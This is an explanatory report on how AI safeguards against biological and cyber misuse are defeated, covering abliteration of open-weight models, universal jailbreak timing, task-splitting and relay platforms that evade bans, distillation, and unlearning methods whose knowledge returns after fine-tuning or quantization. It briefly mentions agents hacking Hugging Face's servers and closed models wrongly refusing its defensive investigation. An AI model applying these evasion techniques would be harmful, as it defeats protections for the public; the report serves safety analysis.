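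Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in showing that his tool is popular. One person may download many models, or the same model several times, so the number of users is probably much lower than 13 million.

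The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has also grown rapidly, from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. By October 2026, CBS News found more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated". Many of these are probably near-copies of one another or versions of small, weak models. How soon someone strips the safeguards from each of the most capable open models would be a better guide to the danger. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that some large models were stripped within days of release.

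Tech Against Terrorism's experiment included two models that had been deliberately stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, so ordinary safeguards stopped many simple requests. But some open-weight models refuse relatively few requests even before anyone tampers with them, so an attacker who uses one may not need to remove its safeguards. On *BioTIER*'s refusal test, the best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 47.1%, GLM 5.2 scored 33.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 5.6%.

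Much less is known about what people do with stripped models, because they run them privately. WXXI News describes mostly anecdotal evidence. Several people on X said they had used such models to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. There are also legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of possible attacks. The figures show that stripped models are easy to get, but not how many attackers use them or how much the models help them.

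Hardware still limits some users. A model with 2.8 trillion weights needs 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per weight, far more than a home computer has. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". Someone with enough money could remove such a model's safeguards and run it as a paid service from a country with lax rules. Customers would have only chat access, but the company would have no wish to stop them from recovering sensitive information. Limiting users to chat or API access therefore protects information only if the provider keeps its safeguards running.

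### Why a release is permanent

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. If that model had a comparable problem, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask websites to take down the old one, but it couldn't make people delete the copies they already have. People also modify open-weight models and share them, often across borders, which makes the copies hard to track.

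Open weights leave little room for error in removal. Suppose a developer filters the training data and discovers a month after release that the filter missed a collection of dangerous documents. If users have only API access, the developer can add a classifier that day and replace the model later. If the weights are open, anyone who wants the information can keep the faulty version. The developer therefore has to find the mistake before release and test the model as an attacker with the weights would use it.

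OpenAI attempted such a test on gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a practice system. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and this contributed to the company's decision to release gpt-oss.

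Such a test does much more than check whether the finished model refuses. But it estimates what attackers can do with the testers' methods and budget, and the weights will still be available when methods improve. Attackers will also need less skill of their own, since they could use one model to help remove another's safeguards. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that lack of engineering expertise is a fragile barrier because AI agents can increasingly do the engineering.

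Few developers seem to evaluate open-weight models in ways suited to such models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one satisfied all four of the approaches the paper proposes. Many failures are to be expected when researchers apply their own standard, but it is still striking that most families satisfied none of the four.

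There are still good reasons to release weights. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defense and let people find and fix vulnerabilities. For example, CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. The letter also claims that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

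### How a closed model's weights get out

A developer that offers only API access may rely on filters, since users can't turn them off. This works only while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. An outsider could steal the weights, an employee could leak them, or they could leak after a limited release. In 2023, Meta offered the first version of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly.

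Theft of a leading closed model's weights could be worse than the release of a typical open-weight model. The closed model is more capable, and its developer may have left hazardous information in the weights because it expected its filters to be enough. A thief gets the weights without the filters. If a criminal group steals the weights and keeps them to itself, fewer people can misuse them than after a public release, but the developer may not know that anyone else has them.

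RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls to protect model weights against 31 highly feasible kinds of attack. The controls, adapted from a catalog published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, are designed so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. They are meant to stop organized criminals and insiders. A state intelligence service has more money and patience, so a developer that met this standard still could not assume that its weights were safe from one.

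A developer may also release the weights itself. Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. For eleven days, the company could monitor every user and change the safeguards. After that, it could do neither for anyone who had downloaded the model. Casper and colleagues point out that staged releases like this let developers watch for unexpected uses before full release. But eleven days is a short time to notice a problem, and far too short to retrain a large model without the hazardous data. A developer that might one day publish its weights has to decide whether to remove such data much earlier, ideally before training.

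### How far open models lag behind closed ones

In 2026, open-weight models are probably between a few months and a year behind the leading closed models. If they were many years behind, their stripped versions might not matter much. Estimates of the lag vary with the date and the measure. A 2024 report by the research organization Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Casper and colleagues give 6 to 12 months, based on work from 2024 and 2025. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, puts it at less than a year, according to WXXI News, and *The Open-Weight Problem* gives an average of roughly three months.

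An average can hide large differences between tasks. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. It did much worse in a joint evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On a simulated 32-step cyberattack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, according to *Guardrails Under Test*. The institutes tested the version that Moonshot was serving, and its intact safety training didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

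The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a capability from attackers. Even if a provider suppresses hazardous help well in its closed model, an attacker may only have to wait until an open-weight model can give the same help. Removing that model's safeguards might then take days, or minutes if the model is small enough for existing tools.

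## When is suppression enough?

A developer that offers its model only through an API has a good case for leaving hazardous information in the weights. Users can get the information only by making the model write it. Someone who wants help with a weapon has to get past the safeguards repeatedly, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice, close the account and fix the weakness. Leaving the information in the weights also preserves the model's knowledge of biology for people with a legitimate use for it.

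The case for suppression is stronger when the safeguards are hard to defeat and the provider responds quickly when someone defeats them.

### The layers

Providers combine several safeguards. OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline misuse detection for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026.

Refusal training acts first. It adds almost no overhead to a request, but its weakness is that the attacker is trying to persuade the same model that decides whether to refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra refuses a broader range of requests that could serve either harmful or harmless purposes when they come from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

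Input classifiers check the request and output classifiers check the answer, separately from the model. A classifier may still flag wording that persuades the model to help, and an output classifier may catch a harmful answer even when the request looked innocent. OpenAI has added classifiers that examine the model's internal signals as well as its text.

Account monitoring covers what a user does over many conversations, and a case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows why it is needed. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work across several sessions into small tasks that each looked like ordinary web development.

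Once the provider has found an attacker, it can ban the account, so the attacker needs a new one, perhaps with a new identity and payment card. It can also patch the weakness the attacker used, which affects everyone else who relied on it. OpenAI retests new models against earlier attacks to check that old weaknesses haven't returned.

### How layers multiply an attacker's effort

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier each stop 90% of an attacker's attempts. If they fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is

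0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

so the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average. Suppose also that each attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban. The attacker will then use up about 50 accounts before succeeding once.

Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that 5% of attempts use a disguise that fools all three layers at once. Each of the other attempts has about a 5.3% chance of getting past each layer, independently of the other layers, so each layer still stops 90% of all attempts when the provider tests it alone.

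| Invented example | Stopped by each layer alone | Past all three layers | Average attempts needed | Average accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent weaknesses | 90% | 0.1% | 1,000 | About 50 |
| Shared weakness | 90% | 5% | 20 | About 2 |

A shared weakness that affects one attempt in twenty has made the system 50 times easier to break, and testing each layer separately would not reveal it. Such weaknesses are likely because a developer may train several layers on similar examples of dangerous requests. Some dangerous requests also look like legitimate research, which is a problem for every layer that reads only the text. Checking who the user is can help here because it relies on different evidence.

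The example also assumes that the attacker starts afresh each time. In practice, attackers look for a jailbreak, which is a way to get a model to answer despite its safeguards. The most useful kind is a universal jailbreak, which works for one request after another. If a project needs answers to 50 questions and each takes 1,000 attempts, the attacker needs 50,000 attempts. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can get the remaining answers with little extra effort until the provider patches the weakness. If that attacker publishes the jailbreak, others can use it without having to find it themselves. The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is therefore a better measure of the safeguards than the share of bad requests they stop.

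### Hours to break through

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Davies's team at the UK's AI Security Institute took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model, using a publicly known attack, and more than seven hours for the later one. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the later model took 40 times as much expert effort.

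This is real progress, but it is uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to obtain help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful content. The time also ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours across providers' latest models. Davies attributes the gains mainly to targeted investment by developers, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. In a public competition, differences in scores on a capability benchmark accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. So developers can't expect safeguards to improve just because their models become more capable.

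The team broke every model it tested. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute also announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could considerably reduce the human effort an attack takes, so the hours from 2025 may overstate the protection the same safeguards give now.

Developers' figures show improvement too. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers may catch some of the requests it didn't refuse. But the tests are OpenAI's own, and high scores on known attacks are weak evidence of how well a model will resist new ones.

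Seven hours is roughly a working day for a team that has spent two years breaking safeguards, and a state laboratory could easily pay for that. A novice working alone would probably take far longer, though the 10-minute result shows that a public attack can help people who couldn't have found it themselves. The seven hours also cover only the search for a jailbreak. An attacker must then keep using it without losing the account, a problem the institute's testers probably didn't face because they work with the developers.

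### Anthropic's biological misuse cases

Anthropic's ban of scientists in 2026 shows how the layers work together against real users. In May, its biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work might lead to a vaccine, but the application placed it at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

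The investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised its users' location by routing their traffic through the United States. It also used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no record of the conversations, which left much less data for account monitoring. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

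Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the ban only briefly interrupted a determined group. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The chikungunya research continued, with Claude providing editorial help.

Removing virology knowledge from Claude would have denied the group Claude's scientific help after the group returned, but it would not have stopped the platform from using a competitor's more permissive model.

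The classifiers led the bird flu researcher to use only Anthropic's weaker models, but they had much less effect in the other three cases. One customer of a reseller used the more capable Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the research was about weakening the virus, though the same findings could help someone strengthen one. In the remaining two cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interference. Anthropic says it intended this, because it built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the toxins were new compounds with possible medical uses.

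A later search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic treats all this as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, but doesn't claim that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. The company can report only the misuse it found, so the cases don't show what share of misuse the safeguards catch.

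Anthropic also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which runs local models on local computers.

### Reversing a safeguard or lifting it for some users

A provider can undo suppression quickly. If a new filter blocks too much harmless biology, the provider can loosen it the same day. After deletion, it would have to retrain the model on the missing information and probably repeat its safety tests. The provider can also quickly add a filter when scientists publish a finding that turns out to be dangerous. *BioTIER*'s repeated tests showed how much refusal rates can change within weeks.

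Suppression can also apply to some users and not others. CBS News reported that closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of an attack on its own servers. Those models could have helped if their providers had known who was asking. A developer who deletes the information can make such exceptions only by keeping a second version of the model.

Trusted-access programs try to make these exceptions safely. The provider checks a user's identity and institution, then relaxes some safeguards for that account but keeps monitoring it. Mathrubhumi (2026) describes OpenAI's Daybreak program as tiered access for vetted cyber defenders, alongside a commercial version of Astra that refuses to create exploits. Anthropic has concluded from its own cases that such programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because no classifier can reliably infer a skilled user's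 intent from the text.

Vetting also has weaknesses. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, so proof of employment would not have shown that the work was safe. A vetted scientist could also pass answers to someone else or have their account stolen. Still, layers of protection are most useful when their weaknesses differ, and getting a real laboratory's credentials is a different obstacle for an attacker than finding clever wording.

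Another proposal is to keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database. The developer would leave the dangerous documents out of the training data, or delete what the model had learned from them. When a trusted user asked a relevant question, the system would search the database and give the model the passages it needed. Other users' requests would never reach the database, and a jailbreak couldn't extract the knowledge from the weights because it wouldn't be there. The provider could also withdraw a document by deleting its entry, which it can't do with a document the model was trained on.

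This design combines removal with controlled access, so it works only if the removal works. The developer also has to protect the database from theft. A model that has never learned a field may make poorer use of a few retrieved passages than one that has, though this loss may be acceptable for facts and protocols. General skills such as programming can't be stored in a database, so the design is less useful for cybersecurity.

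### Fine-tuning services

Customers of a fine-tuning service might upload examples that undo the suppression, deliberately or by accident, so the provider has to restore it after each customer's training.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed an unlearning method called K-FADE that makes this cheap. K-FADE looks for the change in the weights that suppresses the forget set most for a given disturbance to the model's output on the retain set. One step is

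θ_new = θ + η · G⁻¹ · g.

Here θ is the current weights, g is the direction that suppresses the forget set fastest, and η is the step size. The matrix G measures how strongly changes in the weights would alter the model's output on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step smaller in directions that would alter that output more. The full matrix would have a row and a column for every weight, making it too large to compute, so K-FADE uses a compact approximation.

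McKinney and colleagues applied eight such steps to a model with seven billion weights, four for biology and four for cybersecurity. Its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, while its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. Fine-tuning for 200 steps, with eight text samples per step, could restore nearly all of the biology performance. Two rival methods lost their effect even after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. K-FADE retained more of its effect after that training, but failed when the training text was related to the forget set.

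The provider can save the change that unlearning made and add it again to the customer's copy:

θ_served = θ_finetuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original).

For example, a weight might be 5.0 in the original model and 3.0 after unlearning, so the saved update is −2.0. If a customer's fine-tuning then raises the weight to 4.6, the provider adds −2.0 and serves the model with a weight of 2.6. Updating the whole model this way takes one addition per weight and no new unlearning run.

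In McKinney and colleagues' tests, reapplying the update restored some of the suppression, lowering the biology score even for a model they had fine-tuned on part of the forget set. K-FADE's update did this better than the updates from two rival methods. But the tests used three fixed training sets. A customer who expected the update might choose examples to counteract it, so a provider would still need to test each copy and keep its classifiers running.

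All of this works only while the provider keeps the weights private, because the provider then makes the last change before anyone uses the model. Someone with a downloaded copy could omit the update, subtract it, or fine-tune the model again. McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE is not an effective defense for open-weight models.

### When the question changes form

Unlearning may not be enough as the main safeguard for a model behind an API. Ordinary API users can't fine-tune it away, but it can fail when they ask in a different way. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) had models unlearn facts about 200 well-known people and then asked for facts about them in several forms. For example, a user could ask when Stephen King was born, give a sentence with his birth year left blank, or offer several years to choose from.

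The table shows how much three methods reduced the probability of the correct answer in Llama 3 8B, relative to the original model. Refusal tuning teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know, and gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Answer spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tuning | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
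| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| Concept redirection | 71% | 60% | 25% | 29% |

After refusal tuning, the model still gave the right multiple-choice option a probability of 67%, down from 71%. It had mostly learned to refuse questions that resembled its new training examples. It also became much worse at answering plain questions about people it was supposed to remember. Gradient ascent fails because it can make the token "1947" less probable after King's name without changing the probability of the letter that stands for 1947 in a list of options.

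Ye and colleagues propose concept redirection, which changes the model's internal representation of one person into that of another, so that the model answers a question about King with facts about Donald Trump. On this model, it did better than the other two methods in every form, but its effect still varied greatly between forms.

The experiment used fairly small models and harmless facts, but its simulated attacker was also weak, asking simple questions without a specialized jailbreak. A provider that tests its unlearning only with the kind of question it used in training will therefore overestimate the protection. Unlearning can still be useful as one of several layers of protection, as long as the others don't depend on the form of the question in the same way.

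### Conditions for relying on suppression

Suppression can be enough only while the provider alone holds the weights. A theft or a later release would end the protection. The provider must also limit distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first model's replies. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a distillation campaign that it attributes to Alibaba. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or cyberattacks even if the copied exchanges contain little about either, and the original model's safeguards don't carry over. Deleting specific facts from the original might not prevent such help, because the copy also gains general reasoning ability.

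For suppression to be enough, the provider has to be able to detect misuse and respond before it does serious harm. Zero data retention and anonymous resellers make this harder, so the provider should keep records and verify users' identities when it gives access to the most hazardous capabilities. After any fine-tuning, the provider also has to restore the suppression and test the fine-tuned copy.

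Whether suppression is enough also depends on the kind of information. A novice planning a biological attack would need many answers over weeks or months, which gives monitoring time to detect the plan. By contrast, a single successful request can expose a private person's address. Where the law requires erasure, suppressing the address may not be enough, however well the filters work.

Finally, suppression is enough only if the consequences of an occasional failure are tolerable, since experts have broken every system the AI Security Institute tested. Layered safeguards behind an API are probably enough against novices and casual misuse. They protect much less well against a well-funded laboratory that can spend months trying to bypass them and replace its accounts whenever the provider closes them.

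## Do unlearning methods delete information or hide it?

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't rely on filters or account bans, so it needs unlearning to delete hazardous information rather than hide it. Experiments mostly suggest that the common methods hide it. Their loss functions help explain this, because they measure the model's output or its internal signals on certain text, not whether the weights still hold the information.

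### What the methods change

Gradient difference trains the model in reverse on the forget set and normally on the retain set. It minimizes

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain,

where L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary training losses on the two sets and α sets the balance. The ordinary loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. If the model gives "1948" a probability of 0.9 after a sentence about the WHO's founding, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. If the probability falls to 0.01, the loss rises to about 4.6. Because of the minus sign, training now favors the higher loss, so it pushes the probability of 1948 down.

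This loss depends only on the probability the model finally outputs. The model processes text through a stack of layers, each transforming the signals from the one before. A change in the last few layers can make a date improbable even if the earlier layers still retrieve it. Deeb and Roger built such a model. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%, even though the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Further training quickly brought it back to 83%.

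RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, targets internal signals instead of the output. At one chosen layer, it minimizes

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. The layer's signal, a list of several thousand numbers, is h in the model being trained and h₀ in the original. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, and c sets its length. The first term pulls the signals for hazardous text toward this meaningless vector, so the later layers receive noise and the model answers badly. The second term keeps the signals for other text close to their original values.

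A model can satisfy both terms by detecting hazardous text and swamping its signal with noise, without changing the weights that store the hazardous facts. If an attacker blocks the detection or removes the noise, the later layers get a usable signal again.

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also changes internal signals. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe it as making the directions that correspond to unwanted concepts orthogonal, or at right angles, to what they were. RMU gives the signal a fixed destination, whereas circuit breaking only requires it to leave its old direction. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use a closely related loss called MLP Breaking. It applies to the output of the MLPs, the blocks within each layer where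 researchers think models store much of their factual knowledge. For each token of hazardous text, the loss is

L_forget = max(0, h·h₀ / ‖h₀‖²),

with a separate retain term as before. Suppose the original signal is (3, 4). If the signal doesn't change, the loss is (9 + 16)/25 = 1. If training turns it to (4, −3), the loss is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, and there is nothing left to gain. But the signal has only turned, and turning it back would restore it exactly. A real model's signals change in messier ways, but the loss doesn't require the change to be irreversible.

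### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

If a model answers correctly after fine-tuning on the facts it should have forgotten, the fine-tuning may have uncovered those facts or taught them again. Deeb and Roger therefore fine-tune the model on some of the facts and test it on others. They needed independent facts, so that knowing some would not help the model guess the rest.

One of their datasets pairs twentieth-century events with years. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help work out that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. Another is their filtered version of WMDP, which keeps 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. A third groups MMLU questions into broad categories that have little in common with each other. The fourth pairs invented names with random birth years, so its facts are independent by construction. As a check, they took a model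 that had never seen these birth years and retrained it on most of them. It scored at best 31.2% on the rest, where guessing gives 25%.

The experiment, mainly on Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, went as follows:

1. Deeb and Roger divided each dataset into five parts of 157 facts. Four parts, 628 facts in all, formed the retraining set T, and the fifth formed the test set V.
2. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts in T and V, written as ordinary sentences. The methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.
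3. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on the 628 facts in T, now written as multiple-choice questions. They tried six learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) and used the most successful one.
4. They tested the model on the 157 facts in V, which the fine-tuning had not included. They ran the procedure with two choices of V and averaged the results.

The recovery rate compares the result with that of a model that never went through unlearning:

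recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining).

Both models get the retraining because practice with multiple-choice questions might help either one. As an invented example, suppose the original model answers 110 of the 157 test questions correctly after retraining. The unlearned model answers 47 correctly before retraining and 99 after. The unlearned model's recovery rate is 99/110 = 90%.

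For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate overstates how much information was still there, because a model that knew nothing would get about 39 of the 157 questions right by guessing, which would be a recovery rate of 36% in the invented example. If we subtract the lucky guesses from both models' scores, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model regained about 81% of what the original knew.

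The attacker never supplied the answers in V, and the retrained model can't have worked them out from T because the facts are independent. Guessing would have left its accuracy near 25%. The answers must therefore have come from the weights, which means the information survived the unlearning. The unlearning seems to have given the model a general tendency not to output the facts in either T or V, and the retraining seems to have reversed it.

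Deeb and Roger tested whether the retain term had prevented a more thorough deletion by running RMU on the historical dates at much greater strength, until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. Retraining still recovered much of what the model should have forgotten, so even damaging a model this badly doesn't ensure that a particular fact is gone.

Results differed for the random birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, though still high after RMU. If the original model scored close to 100%, a rate below 35% is about what a model that had never seen the birthdays would achieve. Deeb and Roger suspect that the results differed from those for pretrained knowledge because fine-tuning is shallow. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then make it forget them may therefore overstate how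 well a method would work on pretrained knowledge. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer's question led to a correction, retraining mostly failed to recover it.

The test can show that a method failed to delete information, but not that it succeeded. The method might have hidden each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest.

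### Ten unrelated examples

In other 2024 experiments, which required even less from the attacker, Łucki and colleagues gave the attacker full access to versions of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights. They compared RMU with NPO, a method related to gradient ascent that limits how far the model drifts from the original, and with ordinary refusal training on the same topics. The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions. The table shows the three altered models' scores before and after various attacks.

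| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing certain directions from the internal signals | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Removing a small share of the weights (0.9% to 2.4%) | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Reading the answer from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

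The ten examples came from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material. Fine-tuning on them still restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, and it lowered the MMLU score by less than two points. The RMU model regained more accuracy than the model with refusal training did, so by this test a method designed to remove knowledge was easier to undo than one designed only to withhold it. RMU's developers, however, had assumed an attacker without access to the weights.

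Removing directions from a model's internal signals may give the clearest evidence of hiding, because it does not change the weights. Łucki and colleagues found the directions by averaging the differences between the original and unlearned models' signals over many texts. Such an average could hardly contain the answers to 1,273 separate questions. After they subtracted these directions, the RMU model did as well as the original, so its weights must still have held the knowledge.

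However, answers read from the intermediate layers of the RMU-trained model were barely more accurate than guessing. A researcher who ran only that test might have concluded that RMU had deleted the knowledge.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. One version of Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning, 10.8% after unlearning with RMU, and 72.0% after the fine-tuning, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics card. (Unlearned models can score below the 25% expected from guessing because they often give no valid answer.) Doshi and Stickland conclude that the model had learned a filter for harmful questions and still held the information.

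They also tried to get past that filter by changing only the prompt, for example by translating the questions or putting solved examples before them. The largest gains in accuracy were more than tenfold, but from very low scores. One model that an older method had reduced to 3.0% on the biology questions scored 37.4% when they were asked in Hindi, which isn't very far above guessing. Fine-tuning restored much more of the lost accuracy.

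Che and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in the same year. According to Łucki and colleagues, Che's team found that eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU, were vulnerable to off-the-shelf attacks to varying degrees.

Hidden knowledge can also return without an attack. People often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits, to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Xiao and colleagues note that this can restore knowledge the model should have lost. This is probably because unlearning methods change many weights only slightly, to preserve the rest of the model. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, for example, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.5 in both cases and cancels the change. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten facts, so whatever returns must already have been in the weights.

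### Choosing the learning rate

These experiments did not show whether newer methods, especially those built to withstand fine-tuning, would do better. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defenses against retraining on hazardous biology. Nine alter a trained model, and the tenth is a model trained on filtered data. The researchers ran each attack at five learning rates and counted the training steps until the model scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions.

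The table shows some of the results, with the final accuracy followed by the number of steps. RR appears to be representation rerouting, the circuit-breaking method. TAR is a defense trained specifically to resist tampering.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2% | 60.7% (93) | 65.1% (30) | 60.9% (10) |
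| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% (510) | 62.5% (40) | 65.1% (23) |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 44.4% (510) | 57.4% (223) | 62.4% (50) |
| RR | 25.1% | 59.5% (300) | 60.9% (33) | 64.3% (23) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% (510) | 60.9% (126) | 61.8% (66) |

At the lowest learning rate, 510 steps of training barely changed TAR's score, but at five times that rate, TAR failed after 126 steps. An attacker can try several learning rates and keep whichever works, so a defense should be judged by its worst result. None of the ten defenses kept accuracy below 60% at every learning rate.

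This experiment measures something slightly different from Deeb and Roger's. The unmodified model started at only 48.2% and also needed training to pass 60%, so the attack must have taught it something, if only how to handle the questions. The step counts therefore show how little training an attacker needs to restore performance, but they don't separate recovery from relearning. They also show that the resistance reported for several defenses depended on a learning rate that favored the defender.

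Rosati and colleagues also propose a defense, SpecDef, which makes a model very hard to train without changing what it does. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by a single weight, 2. We could replace this weight with two in a row, 20,000 and 0.0001, whose product is also 2. The output is the same, but if a training step raises the second weight by just 0.0001, the output doubles. SpecDef does something similar to a few of a model's weight matrices. When SpecDef was set strong enough, fine-tuning wrecked the model at every learning rate tested, and its score on the biology questions stayed near 20%.

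SpecDef leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so it doesn't delete any knowledge. It would probably make Deeb and Roger's retraining fail, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove that information was deleted. Rosati and colleagues prove that a determined attacker who understands this kind of defense can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the resources needed grow only linearly with the model's size. They conclude that future work needs methods that do more than slow down training.

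### Unlearning in the minor components

The most promising results so far come from a method that Xiao and colleagues published in May 2026. They first studied why retraining reverses unlearning so easily. A model's internal signals vary from text to text, mostly along a few directions that many texts share, called the dominant components. The many directions with little variation are called the minor components. They found that unlearning mainly changes the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of this change. Changes to the minor components last longer.

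In a simplified mathematical model, they derive the share of the change that retraining reverses along component k:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · t),

where σ_k² is the variance of the signals along that component, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. Suppose that c · t = 3. For a component with a variance of 1, retraining reverses 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95% of the change. For one with a variance of 0.01, it reverses only about 3%.

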